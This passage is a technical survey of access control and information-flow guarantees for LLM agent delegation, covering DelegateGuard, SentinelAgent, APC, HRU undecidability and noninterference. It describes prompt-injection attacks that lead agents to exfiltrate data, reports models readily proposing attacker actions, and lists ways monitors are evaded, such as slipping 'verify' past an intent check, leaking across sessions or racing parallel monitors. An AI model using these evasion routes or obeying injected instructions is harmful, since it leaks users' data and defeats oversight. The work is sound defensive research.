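Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let any holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. The issuer attaches a checksum computed with a secret key. A holder can add a restriction, called a caveat, and compute a new checksum from the old one and the caveat. The holder then passes on the token with the new checksum in place of the old one. The recipient cannot remove the caveat, because that would require recovering the old checksum from the new one. P could take a general mail token, add the caveat "only to the address Ana named", and give the result to M.

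M cannot widen that token, but P still has the general one. P also chose the caveat after reading W's digest. If the digest misled P, P could write the wrong address into the caveat, and the checksum would still be valid. The restriction to Ana's address therefore has to be in the token before P receives it.

### Purpose as a set of limits

*DelegateGuard* adds a stated purpose to such narrowing grants. Each grant is a tuple

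G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩,

where h is the holder, p the purpose, L the data labels the holder may carry, O the permitted operations and S the permitted destinations, or sinks. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether someone has revoked the grant. M's grant might have the purpose `report/send`, the operation "transmit", Ana's address as its only sink, and d = 0. A child grant may narrow its parent's purpose, labels, operations and sinks but never widen them, and its d must be smaller. The monitor allows an action only if the right holder requests it, every element lies within the grant, and no grant further up the chain has been revoked.

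The purpose is a path, so `report/send` falls within `report`. The check only compares the path attached to an action with the path in the grant, so a hostile agent could attach any path that fits, whatever its real reason for acting. One group of test attacks did this and gained nothing, because the limits on labels and sinks still applied. This suggests that those limits provide the protection and that the purpose string mainly makes the log easier to read.

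Ana's policy needs some care to fit this scheme. Her access table forbids P to read records, so P can't give R the authority to read them, because P can only pass on authority it holds. A grant also allows any combination of the items in its sets, as OAuth permissions do. If P's grant lists records and web text as labels, and Ana's address and a search engine as sinks, P may send records to the search engine. The trusted component that turns Ana's task into grants, which *DelegateGuard* calls the adapter, can avoid both problems by issuing separate grants to R, W and M and leaving P only the right to call them.

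The outcome then depends on the adapter. In a test with 45 attacks, a minimal grant let none through, but adding one external sink "for convenience" let 30 through with the monitor unchanged. Some other errors, such as a missing operation, instead blocked all the legitimate work.

With correct grants, the monitor stopped every attempt to use a sink outside them. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacks. The monitor was certain to block all of these because each action named something the grant did not contain, so the test mainly shows how readily such models comply. In a longer and more informative test with conversations between agents, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the legitimate sink is a public comment.

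*DelegateGuard*'s Proposition 1 explains the nine leaks. It applies to any monitor that judges an action by its holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and delegation history, but ignores the content and amount of the data. If a permitted sink is visible to outsiders, some run will send a secret through it with the monitor's approval. The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces its text with a secret. Everything the monitor checks stays the same, so it must permit the secret too.

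Because "same" includes the labels, the proposition applies only when a permitted label covers both the harmless text and the secret, as in code review, or when the secret has lost its label. It does not apply to P's search terms if the monitor tracks what they depend on, because a line from the records would then change their label and the monitor could refuse them. But suppose Ana's address belongs to a partner firm. The report may contain confidential content, and no label distinguishes a short summary of the payment history from the whole file. Preventing M from sending the file therefore requires checking the content.

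Checking content can prevent leaks but also block legitimate work. *DelegateGuard* also tested an output monitor that blocked any message containing a secret marker. In 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within granted authority, the monitor allowed no leaks, while *DelegateGuard* allowed three. However, the monitor also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

### Testing the intent itself

Patil's SentinelAgent is designed to check whether each subtask still serves the original request. A service outside the agents issues a signed token for each delegation and enforces seven properties.

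| Property | Requirement | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Authority narrowing | A delegate's scope lies within its delegator's | yes |
| Intent preservation | The subtask does not conflict with the user's goal | no |
| Policy preservation | Every rule attached to the first delegation still applies | yes |
| Reconstructibility | An auditor can trace any action back to the user | yes |
| Cascade containment | Damage after a detected violation has a limit set by the risk level | yes |
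| Scope–action conformance | Every call is on the list permitted for the scope | yes |
| Output conformance | Every output has a permitted type | yes |

A model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, found no violation of the six deterministic properties in 2,744,789 states. This result covers the design only at that size, and any guarantee for a real system depends on implementing the design correctly.

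The intent check has three layers. The first looks for forbidden words such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then checks whether the subtask contradicts the user's goal. If it reports a contradiction, but the subtask contains a harmless word such as "verify" and no forbidden words, the last layer overrides the model. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker can trigger the override by including "verify" and avoiding the forbidden words.

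In Patil's benchmark of 516 scenarios, the complete system caught all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 harmless cases. The intent check did not improve that score, because the checks on calls and outputs caught all 150 attacks without it. Used alone, the off-the-shelf language model recognised 1.7% of malicious subtasks. Training it on 190 examples from government work raised the rate to 88.3%. In a separate test with carefully paraphrased attacks, the intent check caught 3 of 23.

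Patil acknowledges that he designed both the benchmark and the defence, and that he built each attack category so that one of the checks could catch it. He also describes an attack that succeeds only if the intent check is missing. The perfect score without that check therefore reflects the choice of scenarios more than whether a system can do without the check.

Patil argues that any deterministic algorithm that checks intent will produce both false positives and false negatives unless the delegations use a formal grammar. He argues partly by analogy with Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. He does not claim a formal reduction, and the analogy proves little by itself.

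His eight examples are more persuasive. "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or a sale of data to insurers. A checker that receives only this sentence must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. *DelegateGuard*'s Proposition 1 uses the same reasoning. The error comes mainly from missing information rather than determinism, since a randomized checker would also be wrong some of the time.

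Ana's policy can supply some of that information by replacing free text with a form. P's request to W would have one field, the name to search for, and the monitor would accept only a name from Ana's own message, so P could no longer send W an ambiguous subtask. The form for R would require the customer number from Ana's task, which would stop P from fetching the other customer's file. However, P would have to ask Ana before following up a subsidiary it discovers on the web.

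### Evidence and permission

Outside information is still useful when requests are restricted in this way. Suppose a web page states that the customer's reports should now go to a new address. In the logic, W can truthfully say that the page says so, and P may mention it in the report. The statement could change the recipient only if the page controlled the choice of recipient, and nobody has given it that power.

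Ana can deliberately give outside information such power, for example by letting a trusted directory supply the address of a contact she has named. In the logic, this is a conditional grant that makes x the recipient if the directory lists x as the contact's address. Finding the same address on a web page would not satisfy the condition, even if the address were correct.

Approvals work in the same way. A retrieved document stating that a manager has approved a payment proves only that the document contains that statement. A monitor that requires approval needs an authenticated statement from the manager. *DelegateGuard* makes this distinction in its data format. It records which channel influenced an action, such as a tool result or another agent's message, but this record is used only for later review and never to permit an action. A program can raise its trust in an outside value only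 through an explicit step called endorsement.

Untrusted evidence can reasonably make the system more cautious. If W reports that the customer's mail accounts have been hacked, P may stop and ask Ana before sending anything. The page's author may be lying and could delay the report this way, but the report would not go to a stranger.

### Switching back and revocation

Once M has sent the report and the process returns to planning, the process is no longer justified in acting as M, but M's credential may still be valid. Under token exchange, the new token is not tightly linked to the original, so cancelling Ana's token does not necessarily cancel R's. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation to pass revocations on.

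In *DelegateGuard*, revoking a grant also invalidates everything delegated from it. This matters when a subagent resumes with queued work after the user has cancelled the task. In all five test cases of this kind, *DelegateGuard* blocked the action, while a plain list of permitted tools allowed it.

Abadi and colleagues suggest a method for delegations that must last for hours. The user delegates to the workstation together with a temporary key, and the workstation uses the key to keep renewing a short-lived permission. When the user leaves, the workstation deletes the key, which makes the original certificate useless even though it is still valid. The software running Ana's agent could do the same at each switch, creating a key when the process becomes M and destroying it when M has finished.

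Revocation also takes time to reach an agent. SentinelAgent checks every high-risk call with the central service, so no such call succeeds after a revocation. For medium-risk calls, agents check only at intervals and may continue after a revocation until the next check. SentinelAgent only audits low-risk calls afterwards. Revocation also doesn't remove what the model has already read. If R's extract is still in the context after the process stops being R, the history must continue to show it.

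*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a subject may have more than one source of authority, its current permissions are not enough to decide what it keeps after a revocation. Suppose the company lets P read records, and P lets R read them. In a second case, the company has also given R the right directly. P and R have the same permissions in both cases, but if the company revokes P's right, R loses access in the first case and keeps it in the second.

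A monitor therefore has to record who granted what to whom. Choi and colleagues let two histories share a state only if every later sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. They prove that, for N agents and one right, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) different states can have the same record of who can reach whom through grants. For the four subjects in Ana's example, that is 64. To see why, suppose the agents form a chain in which each grants the right to the next. An additional grant that skips ahead along the chain doesn't change who can reach whom, but it can determine whether its recipient keeps the right once someone revokes the other grants to that agent.

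For N agents, exact monitoring needs memory proportional to N² for each right if rights can be revoked, and proportional to N if they cannot. For a thousand agents, N² bits is about 125 kilobytes, which a database can easily store. Allowing each agent only one grantor per right would reduce the memory needed, but an agent would have no backup if that grantor lost its authority.

The policy must also specify what happens when a subject regains a role. Choi and colleagues compare two rules. Under persistent revocation, P's grants stay on record while P has no authority and become active again if P regains it. Under cascading revocation, the grants disappear and P has to issue them again. Cascading revocation seems safer for agents, because P may return to its role for a different task, and R should not regain access that nobody has reconsidered.

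A language model should not be responsible for keeping this record. In one test, two open models had to update a short memory as grants and revocations arrived, then answer questions about access. The questions came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and a pair counted only if both answers were right. The models got 57 and 61 of 96 pairs right using their own memories, and 94 and 88 using an exact record that would have fitted in the same space. In another test, a model attempted eight unauthorised actions under an advisory authorisation check and eight under a binding one. All eight took effect under the advisory check and none under the binding check, although the model's judgements about access were no better with the binding check.

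## Proving that access limits hold through every switch

A monitor can decide every request correctly and still let W end up reading customer records. P might start a new subagent, an administrator might widen the subagent's role, and W might later take over its work, with each step valid under the rules at that moment. The *safety question* is whether any sequence of switches and grants can give a subject a right that it must never have. Here σ₀ is the state when Ana submits her task, and σ → σ′ is one permitted switch, grant or revocation. The records are safe from W if no sequence σ₀ → σ₁ → … → σₙ ends in a state where W may read them.

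A program can try to answer this by exploring every state the rules allow. The alternative is to find an *invariant*, a statement that is true in the starting state σ₀ and that no permitted step can make false. If the invariant rules out the forbidden right, no sequence of permitted steps can grant it. An invariant for Ana's task might be "no subject in the delegation chain holds a right outside Ana's grant". Proving it requires checking the starting state and each kind of step once.

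### Scopes that can only narrow

Muruaga proves an invariant of this sort for his authorisation system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). Every subject in a delegation chain has a scope

S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is a set of resources (not the record reader), A a set of action types such as "read" or "send", D a set of data classifications, and X a set of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. Combining two scopes intersects the permissions and accumulates the prohibitions:

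S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When subject i − 1 delegates to subject i, software outside the models computes the new scope as Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ⊓ roleᵢ, where roleᵢ is the scope someone wrote for that role. A delegate can lose permissions and gain prohibitions, but never the reverse.

Each subject also has budgets, one of which limits damage. Every resource r has a score blast(r) between 0 and 1, with default weights of 0.4 for how many people or systems an action on it affects, 0.4 for how hard the effect is to reverse, and 0.2 for how sensitive the data are. Let βᵢ be subject i's ceiling and cᵢ the amount already spent. The resources it can still affect are

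reach(i) = R(Sᵢ) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − cᵢ}.

Muruaga's first theorem is that reach(i) ⊆ reach(i − 1) at every link of the chain. The new scope is an intersection, so R(Sᵢ) ⊆ R(Sᵢ₋₁). The ceiling never rises along the chain, so βᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁. Each subject inherits its parent's spending, so cᵢ ≥ cᵢ₋₁. The remaining budget βᵢ − cᵢ is therefore at most the parent's, and the parent can also reach any resource that subject i can. By induction, this holds from Ana down to the last subagent. An attacker who takes over a subagent gains at most what that subagent could reach.

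Suppose Ana's session covers the customer's file, her chosen address and her calendar. Muruaga's illustrative scores for such resources are 0.72, 0.78 and 0.14. Suppose also that the session's ceiling is 4 and that each delegation multiplies it by 0.7, his suggested default.

| Position | Resources | Actions | Data | Prohibited pairs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's session | file, address, calendar | read, send, post | public, confidential | read + post | 4.00 |
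| P | file, address | read, send, post | public, confidential | read + post, send + post | 2.80 |
| R | file | read | confidential | same as P | 1.96 |
| M | address | send | public, confidential | same as P | 1.96 |

Even if R's role definition also listed the calendar, R would not receive it, because P doesn't have it. R reads the file, which uses 0.72. If all subjects share one running total, M then has 1.24 left. Sending the report uses 0.78 and leaves 0.46, too little for a second message. The result depends heavily on the initial ceiling. If that were 3, M's ceiling would be 1.47 and only 0.75 would remain after R's read, so the monitor would refuse Ana's report.

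The shared total matters because R and M are siblings, and the theorem compares a subject only with those above it. It requires M to inherit P's total, but not R's. If siblings kept separate totals, P could start ten mail senders, each able to send two messages, and the theorem would still hold. The same gap let the two purchasing agents together buy one item too many. The inheritance must also be continuous, so if P's total rises after it starts R, the monitor has to raise R's total as well.

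As with *DelegateGuard*'s grants, P must hold the rights it passes on, but Ana's access table denies P those rights. So unless trusted software delegates directly to R and M, the scope is only an upper limit, and the table must remain as a second check on what each subject may do itself.

Role switches inside one process need similar care, because narrowing is irreversible within a session. If P's process becomes M and then has to plan again, it cannot derive the planner's scope from M's. The monitor must return the process to its earlier position in the chain while keeping the spending and history accumulated since.

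### Combinations of permitted actions

Narrowing doesn't stop a subject from combining two actions that it is allowed to perform separately. APC uses X to prevent this. The monitor records which action types have occurred in the session and denies any action that would complete a prohibited pair.

Muruaga's second theorem assumes that every prohibited outcome requires some particular pair of action types, and that X contains at least one such pair for each outcome. Under these assumptions, no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. If one did, it would have to include both actions of a pair in X. The earlier action would already be in the history when the monitor checked the later one, so the monitor would have denied the later action, contradicting the premise that every action was admitted.

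The proof is this short because it relies heavily on assumptions. One is that X is complete. In a test on InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents with tools, the full list blocked every attempt to steal data, but 39.9% of the attempts succeeded when one pair was missing. Another assumption is that someone has assigned each tool to the right action type. In another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the classifier had labelled two data-export tools as "write".

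The monitor must also approve actions one at a time. Suppose the policy prohibits the pair "read record" and "fetch page", and R and W make their requests at the same time. If two copies of the monitor check the requests in parallel, neither finds the other action in the history, so both requests pass.

Banning pairs of actions is too coarse for Ana's task. Her report requires reading a record and sending a message, so a ban on that pair would block it. APC can lift the ban before the session starts if the declared task authorises both actions, but then only M's resource list, which contains a single address, prevents mail to a stranger. A ban on reading a record and fetching a page in the same session would also stop the honest run, in which W does its research first. Muruaga proves a similar result for ordered sequences, so a policy can instead prohibit "read record, then fetch page", which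 stops the search-term leak but allows the earlier research.

The histories cover only one session, so an attacker can get past the check by reading data in one session and sending it in the next. Muruaga's own test confirmed this.

### Testing with a compromised model

A weak monitor can look effective if the model happens to resist an attack. To avoid this, Muruaga inserted the benchmark's own attack call into the run after the model's first legitimate tool call, regardless of what the model would have chosen. He did this for 609 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's four domains.

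| Type of attack | Success without defence | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The prohibited combinations account for most of the first row. The other two rows depend mainly on a check that compares each action with a task description fixed before the session. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as one the task required, such as creating a calendar event. The other four were able to delete files because X did not prohibit reading and deleting in the same session.

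APC is much weaker against attacks that need only one permitted action. In InjecAgent, 60.4% of these attacks still succeeded because APC doesn't check the details of individual calls.

The larger of the two utility losses mentioned earlier, 13.9 percentage points, occurred when the monitor refused every action that needed human approval. The loss was 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. It varied considerably by domain. In the office tasks, the agent completed 96.2% without APC, 81.5% when the monitor refused those actions, and 86.7% with simulated approvals. In the travel tasks, approvals removed the loss entirely.

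The 3,154 test instances also include 1,454 static cases from InjecAgent and the other benchmark, 99 delegation chains, 43 attack variants of Muruaga's own, and 949 utility runs that overlap with the 609 attack combinations. No one has machine-checked the theorems, and Muruaga evaluated his own system. He wrote the lists of prohibited actions for each domain and corrected unworkable policies before the final runs, so the zeros show that the monitor works when its lists fit the attacks. They are weaker evidence of how well it would work with a company's first list. Progent, an earlier tool with rules for individual tool calls, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison, with about the same utility, so prohibiting combinations is not the only way to get this result.

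### Why no program can settle every case

Muruaga's theorems cover one carefully designed set of rules. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can answer the safety question for every set of rules.

Their model is a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The matrix changes only through commands, which test for rights and then carry out basic operations: entering or deleting a right, and creating or destroying a subject or object. Two commands for subagents could be:

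```
command start(p, s)
  if spawn in (p, p)
  then create subject s
       enter own into (p, s)
end

command lend(p, s, f)
  if own in (p, s) and read in (p, f)
  then enter read into (s, f)
end
```

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a matrix cell that did not contain it. Most useful systems let owners share things on purpose, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether the others can leak the right.

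The proof shows that such commands can imitate any computer program. It uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape divided into cells. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject holds the symbol in its cell as a right over itself, and the subject at the machine's current position also holds a right named after the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. If the machine moves past the last subject's cell, the command creates a new subject. The right named after the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether that happens.

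There is even a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix. A search will eventually find a leak if there is one, but it may never stop if the system is safe.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects this result. They also questioned its definition of a leak, which includes a subject regaining a right it had lost. Under that definition, M leaks "send" whenever it gives up the mail role and takes it back. They prefer to ask whether a particular subject can obtain a particular right that it lacked at the start. This question fits Ana's policy better and is also undecidable in general. Their version ignores a right that one command both enters and deletes, but a process can read a whole file between the start and end of a switch. A model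 of an agent should therefore treat the two as separate commands.

### Restrictions that make the question decidable

Harrison and colleagues compare their result with one about grammars. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can prove a particular programming language unambiguous, and tests exist for large classes of grammars. The known testable classes of access rules differ in what they exclude. *Decidability* (2014), a set of course slides, lists several that are not in the original paper.

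| Restriction | Safety question |
|---|---|
| None | undecidable |
| No deletion or destruction | undecidable |
| One operation per command | NP-complete |
| No creation of subjects or objects | PSPACE-complete |
| At most one condition per command, and no deletion or destruction | decidable |
| At most one condition per command, and no destruction | decidable |
| Take-grant rules | decidable in linear time |

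For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed leak, but no known method always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with a moderate amount of memory but are probably harder. For these problems, the shortest leak may take an exponential number of steps.

Allowing only one operation per command rules out `start`, which both creates a subagent and makes P its owner. If `start` only created the subagent, nothing in the matrix would connect it to P. Harrison and colleagues themselves considered this class too limited for real systems.

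The take-grant model uses a fixed set of rules instead. A subject with the "take" right over another subject may take any right the other holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over another may pass on any right it holds. Subjects may also create new objects and remove rights. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that the safety question for such a system can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

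The speed comes from how little the rules can express. Suppose P has "take" over R and "grant" over M. P can then take R's right to read the file and grant it to M, so the system is unsafe after two steps. A policy writer would want to let P pass on the mail right but not the file right, which the basic take-grant rules cannot express.

### Reaching a role through assignments

Companies usually give permissions to roles and let administrators assign people to those roles. The safety question is whether a given user can ever obtain a given role. Jha, Li and colleagues analysed this question in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* for a widely studied set of administrative rules. An assignment rule specifies who may assign a role and which roles the user receiving it must or must not already have. Other rules let an administrator revoke a role, or make two roles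 mutually exclusive.

| Conditions for assignment | Revocation | Exclusive roles | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | polynomial |
| Roles the user must have | yes | no | polynomial |
| Roles the user must have | no | yes | NP-complete |
| Roles the user must or must not have | no | no | NP-complete |
| Roles the user must have | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Roles the user must or must not have | yes | no | PSPACE-complete |

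If conditions only require roles and no roles exclude each other, losing a role never helps a user gain another, so a program can keep adding every role the user qualifies for until nothing changes. If there is no revocation, each role needs at most one assignment, so the sequences are short, but there may be very many to try. The hardest cases combine revocation with conditions that holding a role can violate. A user may then have to give up one role to gain another and later recover the first, many times.

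Agents can easily produce the hardest case, which combines a "must not have" condition with revocation. Suppose a process may become a mail sender only if it is not currently a web reader. That rule is a "must not have" condition, and switching roles requires revocation. The rule also protects less than it appears to, because a process can stop being a web reader, keep everything it has read, and then become the mail sender.

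Small systems can often still be checked. Jha and colleagues ran the model checker NuSMV on a generated policy with 100 roles and 250 rules, and it did not finish within 30 minutes. After preprocessing removed the rules that could not affect the answer, 20 rules remained and the check took less than a second. Another policy had only 25 roles, but 57 of its 79 rules remained after preprocessing, and the check took 73 seconds. The number of relevant rules therefore mattered more than the number of roles.

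In their question, they also specify which people they trust not to cause trouble. In their bank example, moving a cashier to loan officer takes three administrators, so the bank is safe from this change if any one of them refuses. For Ana's system, one would trust the software that starts subagents and assume that the models may request anything.

Two assumptions fit agents less well. The first is that administrators are separate from ordinary users, whereas P does part of the task and also starts other subjects. Yang, Gofman and colleagues study the problem without that separation in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, and Jha and colleagues note that their version of the problem stays in PSPACE without it. The second assumption is that the set of roles is fixed. Adding parameters to roles, as in "reader of customer 417's file",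 can make the question undecidable again.

### Subagents without a limit

The Turing machine proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects to serve as tape, and a planner that can start subagents without limit provides one. Unlimited creation alone doesn't make the question undecidable, since take-grant systems also allow it and their safety question is decidable. The rules must also let the links between subagents determine which rights they can get next. A policy under which one subagent may act only after another has approved, and may then appoint a third, is a step toward such rules.

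A limit on nesting depth, which Claude Code has, does not restore decidability. One parent could start its children one after another and link each to the next, and this row of children at depth one would serve as the tape. The number of children needs a limit too. If each subject can start at most b others and the depth is at most d, a session has at most 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ subjects. A limit on how many subjects exist at once would also be enough if the rest of the state is finite, because the matrix then has only finitely many possible forms.

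The number of states is finite but can still be enormous. With b = 3 and d = 2 there are 13 subjects. With four kinds of right and one file, the matrix has 13 × 14 cells and 2⁷²⁸ possible contents. Most of these contents are unreachable, but a program that listed them one by one would never finish. Practical checkers have to handle many states together, as NuSMV does.

Templates offer a better bound. In Sandhu's Schematic Protection Model, every subject has a type, and rules specify which types may create which. His 1988 analysis covers schemes that are acyclic, meaning that no type can create its own ancestors, and attenuating, meaning that creation adds no authority. He later proved that safety is undecidable when types can create each other in a cycle. Sandhu (1991) showed that the efficiently decidable cases still include take-grant systems and the Bell–LaPadula model of military secrecy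 levels.

Ana's system is acyclic if P may start only R, W and M, and these may start nothing. An allowlist of subagent types can enforce this. P may then start any number of record readers, but under rules that only add rights, the second can obtain nothing that the first could not, so the analysis needs only one of each type. This reasoning fails for rules that depend on a count, such as a limit on purchases. If P may start another planner, the system is no longer acyclic, and if P may write a new template during the run, the set of types is no longer fixed.

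Proving this property under the narrowing rule requires no such limits. Muruaga's induction covers a chain of any length, and P can start any number of subagents without giving any of them more authority than P has. The undecidability result rules out a program that checks every policy, but it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular policy designed to be provable. The drawback is that the policy can't give a subagent authority that its parent lacks.

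Limiting subagents can be useful even when a proof does not require it. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) describes a coding agent whose subagents mostly work in disposable copies of a repository, until one asks for a secret or for permission to deploy the result. Each descendant that receives such authority adds a possible path to irreversible harm. A system could set a hard limit on the number of children or apply a risk charge to each new one. For access limits, the number of subagents with authority over something outside the disposable copies matters more than the total number of subagents.

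Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, derive a related impossibility result from the programs that agents run. In their example, an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, a verifier must predict whether the first program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. With fixed limits on memory and running time, the problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete.

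This result concerns exact predictions about what arbitrary programs do. A monitor that permits mail only to Ana's address doesn't need such predictions, because it can refuse every other address whatever program R runs, though it will also block some harmless messages. Franco and Gershenson also show that individually safe agents can be unsafe together. An example is an agent that can only read records paired with one that can only send mail. The invariant therefore has to cover the state of the whole session rather than each agent separately.

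## Proving that information stays within limits when the subject changes

The search-term leak breaks no rule in Ana's access table, and P can cause it without copying anything from the records. Suppose P reads R's extract, sees late payments, and asks W to search for the customer's name with the word "insolvency". Whoever runs the site that W visits can guess that the customer pays late. A secret can reach M in the same way, inside a summary, because the table allows R to read and M to send but doesn't cover the text that passes between them.

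A filter that looks for copied passages would miss this search term. The term still leaks information, because P would have searched for something else if the records had been different. A definition of leakage therefore has to compare what P did with what it would have done given different records.

### Comparing two runs

Goguen and Meseguer defined a property called noninterference in 1982. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2018) restates the definition for a simple machine. Each action a belongs to one subject, dom(a), and each subject u makes an observation obs_u(s) when the machine is in state s. The policy is a relation in which u ↝ v means that u may inform v. Every subject may inform itself.

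Let α be a sequence of actions, s₀·α the state it leads to, and purge_u(α) what remains of α after deleting every action by a subject that may not inform u. The system is secure if, for every α and every u,

obs_u(s₀·α) = obs_u(s₀·purge_u(α)).

So each subject must see what it would have seen if the forbidden actions had never happened.

In the first example, P is part of the machine, so the only subjects are Ana, R and W. Ana may inform R and W, but R may not inform W. Ana names Tarn Bakery as the customer, R loads its overdue balance, and Ana starts the search. W observes the search terms. One version of the planner always searches for news, and another searches for "insolvency" when the balance is above zero.

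| Run | W sees, fixed planner | W sees, adaptive planner |
|---|---|---|
| name, load €0, start | Tarn Bakery news | Tarn Bakery news |
| name, load €4,200, start | Tarn Bakery news | Tarn Bakery insolvency |
| name, start | Tarn Bakery news | Tarn Bakery news |

Purging R's action from either of the first two runs produces the third, so W must see the same terms in all three. The fixed planner meets this requirement, but the adaptive planner does not.

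An auditor would have to compare runs to see the failure. The log of the €4,200 run alone would show a search that Ana might well have wanted. Properties that can be checked only by comparing runs are called *hyperproperties*. A monitor that watches one run cannot check them directly, so Ana's Datalog policy blocks every web request that *might* depend on the records.

The definition compares only the observation at the end of each run, but it also covers an attacker who remembers earlier observations. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2018) proves for a family of such definitions that comparing final observations over all runs gives the same verdict as comparing everything a subject has seen. The definition misses leaks through timing, because the model gives subjects no clock. If P pauses for longer after reading a bad payment history, and W receives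 its request later, the definition doesn't count the delay as a leak. The machine is also deterministic, so random choices need separate treatment. One can represent them as the actions of an extra subject. Probabilistic noninterference, a variant used for programs that call language models, compares probabilities instead.

### Information that must pass through a reviewer

Suppose the company adds a reviewer, V, who checks R's extract before M may use it. The policy allows R ↝ V and V ↝ M, but not R ↝ M. Such a policy is *intransitive*, because permission to inform doesn't carry over from one link to the next. Intransitive policies are common in military systems. In one design that Eggert and colleagues describe, the body of a message can leave the secret side only through an encryption device, while the header passes through a component that checks it.

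The system does what the company wanted, but Goguen and Meseguer's definition wrongly classifies it as insecure. Let r be R's report of a late payment and v the reviewer's release of whatever R has reported. M sees 1 after the run r v, because the reviewer has released the report, and 0 after v alone. Purging the first run for M deletes r, since R may not inform M, and leaves v alone. The definition therefore requires M to see the same thing after both runs.

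Haigh and Young proposed a repair, which Rushby refined in 1992. Their *intransitive purge* keeps an action if later actions in the run could have carried its effect to the observer through permitted links. The procedure works backwards from the end of the run, starting with a set of relevant subjects that contains only the observer. It keeps an action, and adds the action's subject to the set, if that subject may inform a member of the set. For the run r v and the observer M, v stays because V ↝ M, and r then stays because R ↝ V. For the run v r, the procedure correctly deletes r, because the release came too early to carry the report, so M must see the same after v r as after v.

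Van der Meyden found a flaw in this repair too. Suppose R₁ reports missed payments to reviewer V₁, R₂ reports complaints to reviewer V₂, and each reviewer may inform M. Neither reviewer may learn when the other's reader reported. If both reviewers have released their reports to M, the intransitive purge keeps the two reports and two releases in their original order. A system that reveals to M whether the complaint was reported before the missed payment therefore passes the test, even though the reviewers could not work out that order by pooling everything they may know.

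Van der Meyden's alternative, *TA-security*, builds up the most that each subject may know. At the start this is nothing, written ε. When action a follows the sequence α,

ta_u(αa) = (ta_u(α), ta_dom(a)(α), a) if dom(a) ↝ u, and ta_u(αa) = ta_u(α) otherwise.

When a subject acts, it thus passes on the fact that it acted and everything it may know, but only to those it may inform. The system is secure if u sees the same after α as after β whenever ta_u(α) = ta_u(β). In the example, V₁ may know (ε, ε, r₁) and V₂ may know (ε, ε, r₂), whichever reader reported first. M may therefore know the same for both orders, so a system that reveals the order to M is insecure.

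TA-security lets an automated reviewer pass on information it is permitted to know, even if it has never seen it. For example, if V approves an extract without opening it, and the approval releases the extract to M, the system is still TA-secure. A stricter definition, *TO-security*, lets a subject pass on only what it has observed. According to Eggert and colleagues, a program can check TA-security of a finite-state system in polynomial time, but no program can check TO-security for every such system.

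None of these definitions limits what V lets through. A reviewer satisfies R ↝ V ↝ M whether it releases the whole payment file or a one-line summary. Eggert and colleagues present intransitive policies as descriptions of a system's architecture, with trusted components that need their own proofs. They describe such components as simple enough to verify, but a language model acting as V is not that simple.

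### When the policy itself changes

Ana's search rule lets P inform W only until P has seen the records, so the permitted links depend on what has already happened. Eggert and van der Meyden write α ⊨ u ↝ v to mean that u may inform v after the actions α. A role switch also changes the permitted links, as when a planning process becomes a mail sender and the same process may then inform a different set of subjects.

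A change of policy can itself reveal something. Suppose a compliance officer, K, decides whether Tarn Bakery is cleared for outside research, and K's decision is confidential. P may inform W only after K has cleared the customer, and K may inform neither of them. P knows nothing of the decision and asks for a search in any case, but the request reaches W only if clearance has come. Compare two runs:

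- *ask*: W receives nothing.
- *clear, ask*: W receives "Tarn Bakery news".

In the second run, P had permission to inform W when it asked. But W can now infer that K has cleared the customer, even though no chain of permissions ever leads from K to W. This adapts an example from Eggert and van der Meyden, who argue that it has two reasonable readings.

Under the *permissive* reading, an explicit permission takes precedence. The definition of ta changes only in its test, which is now whether the policy after α permits dom(a) to inform u. W's permitted knowledge is then ε after *ask* and (ε, ε, ask) after *clear, ask*. Because these values differ, W may observe different things after the two sequences, and the system is secure.

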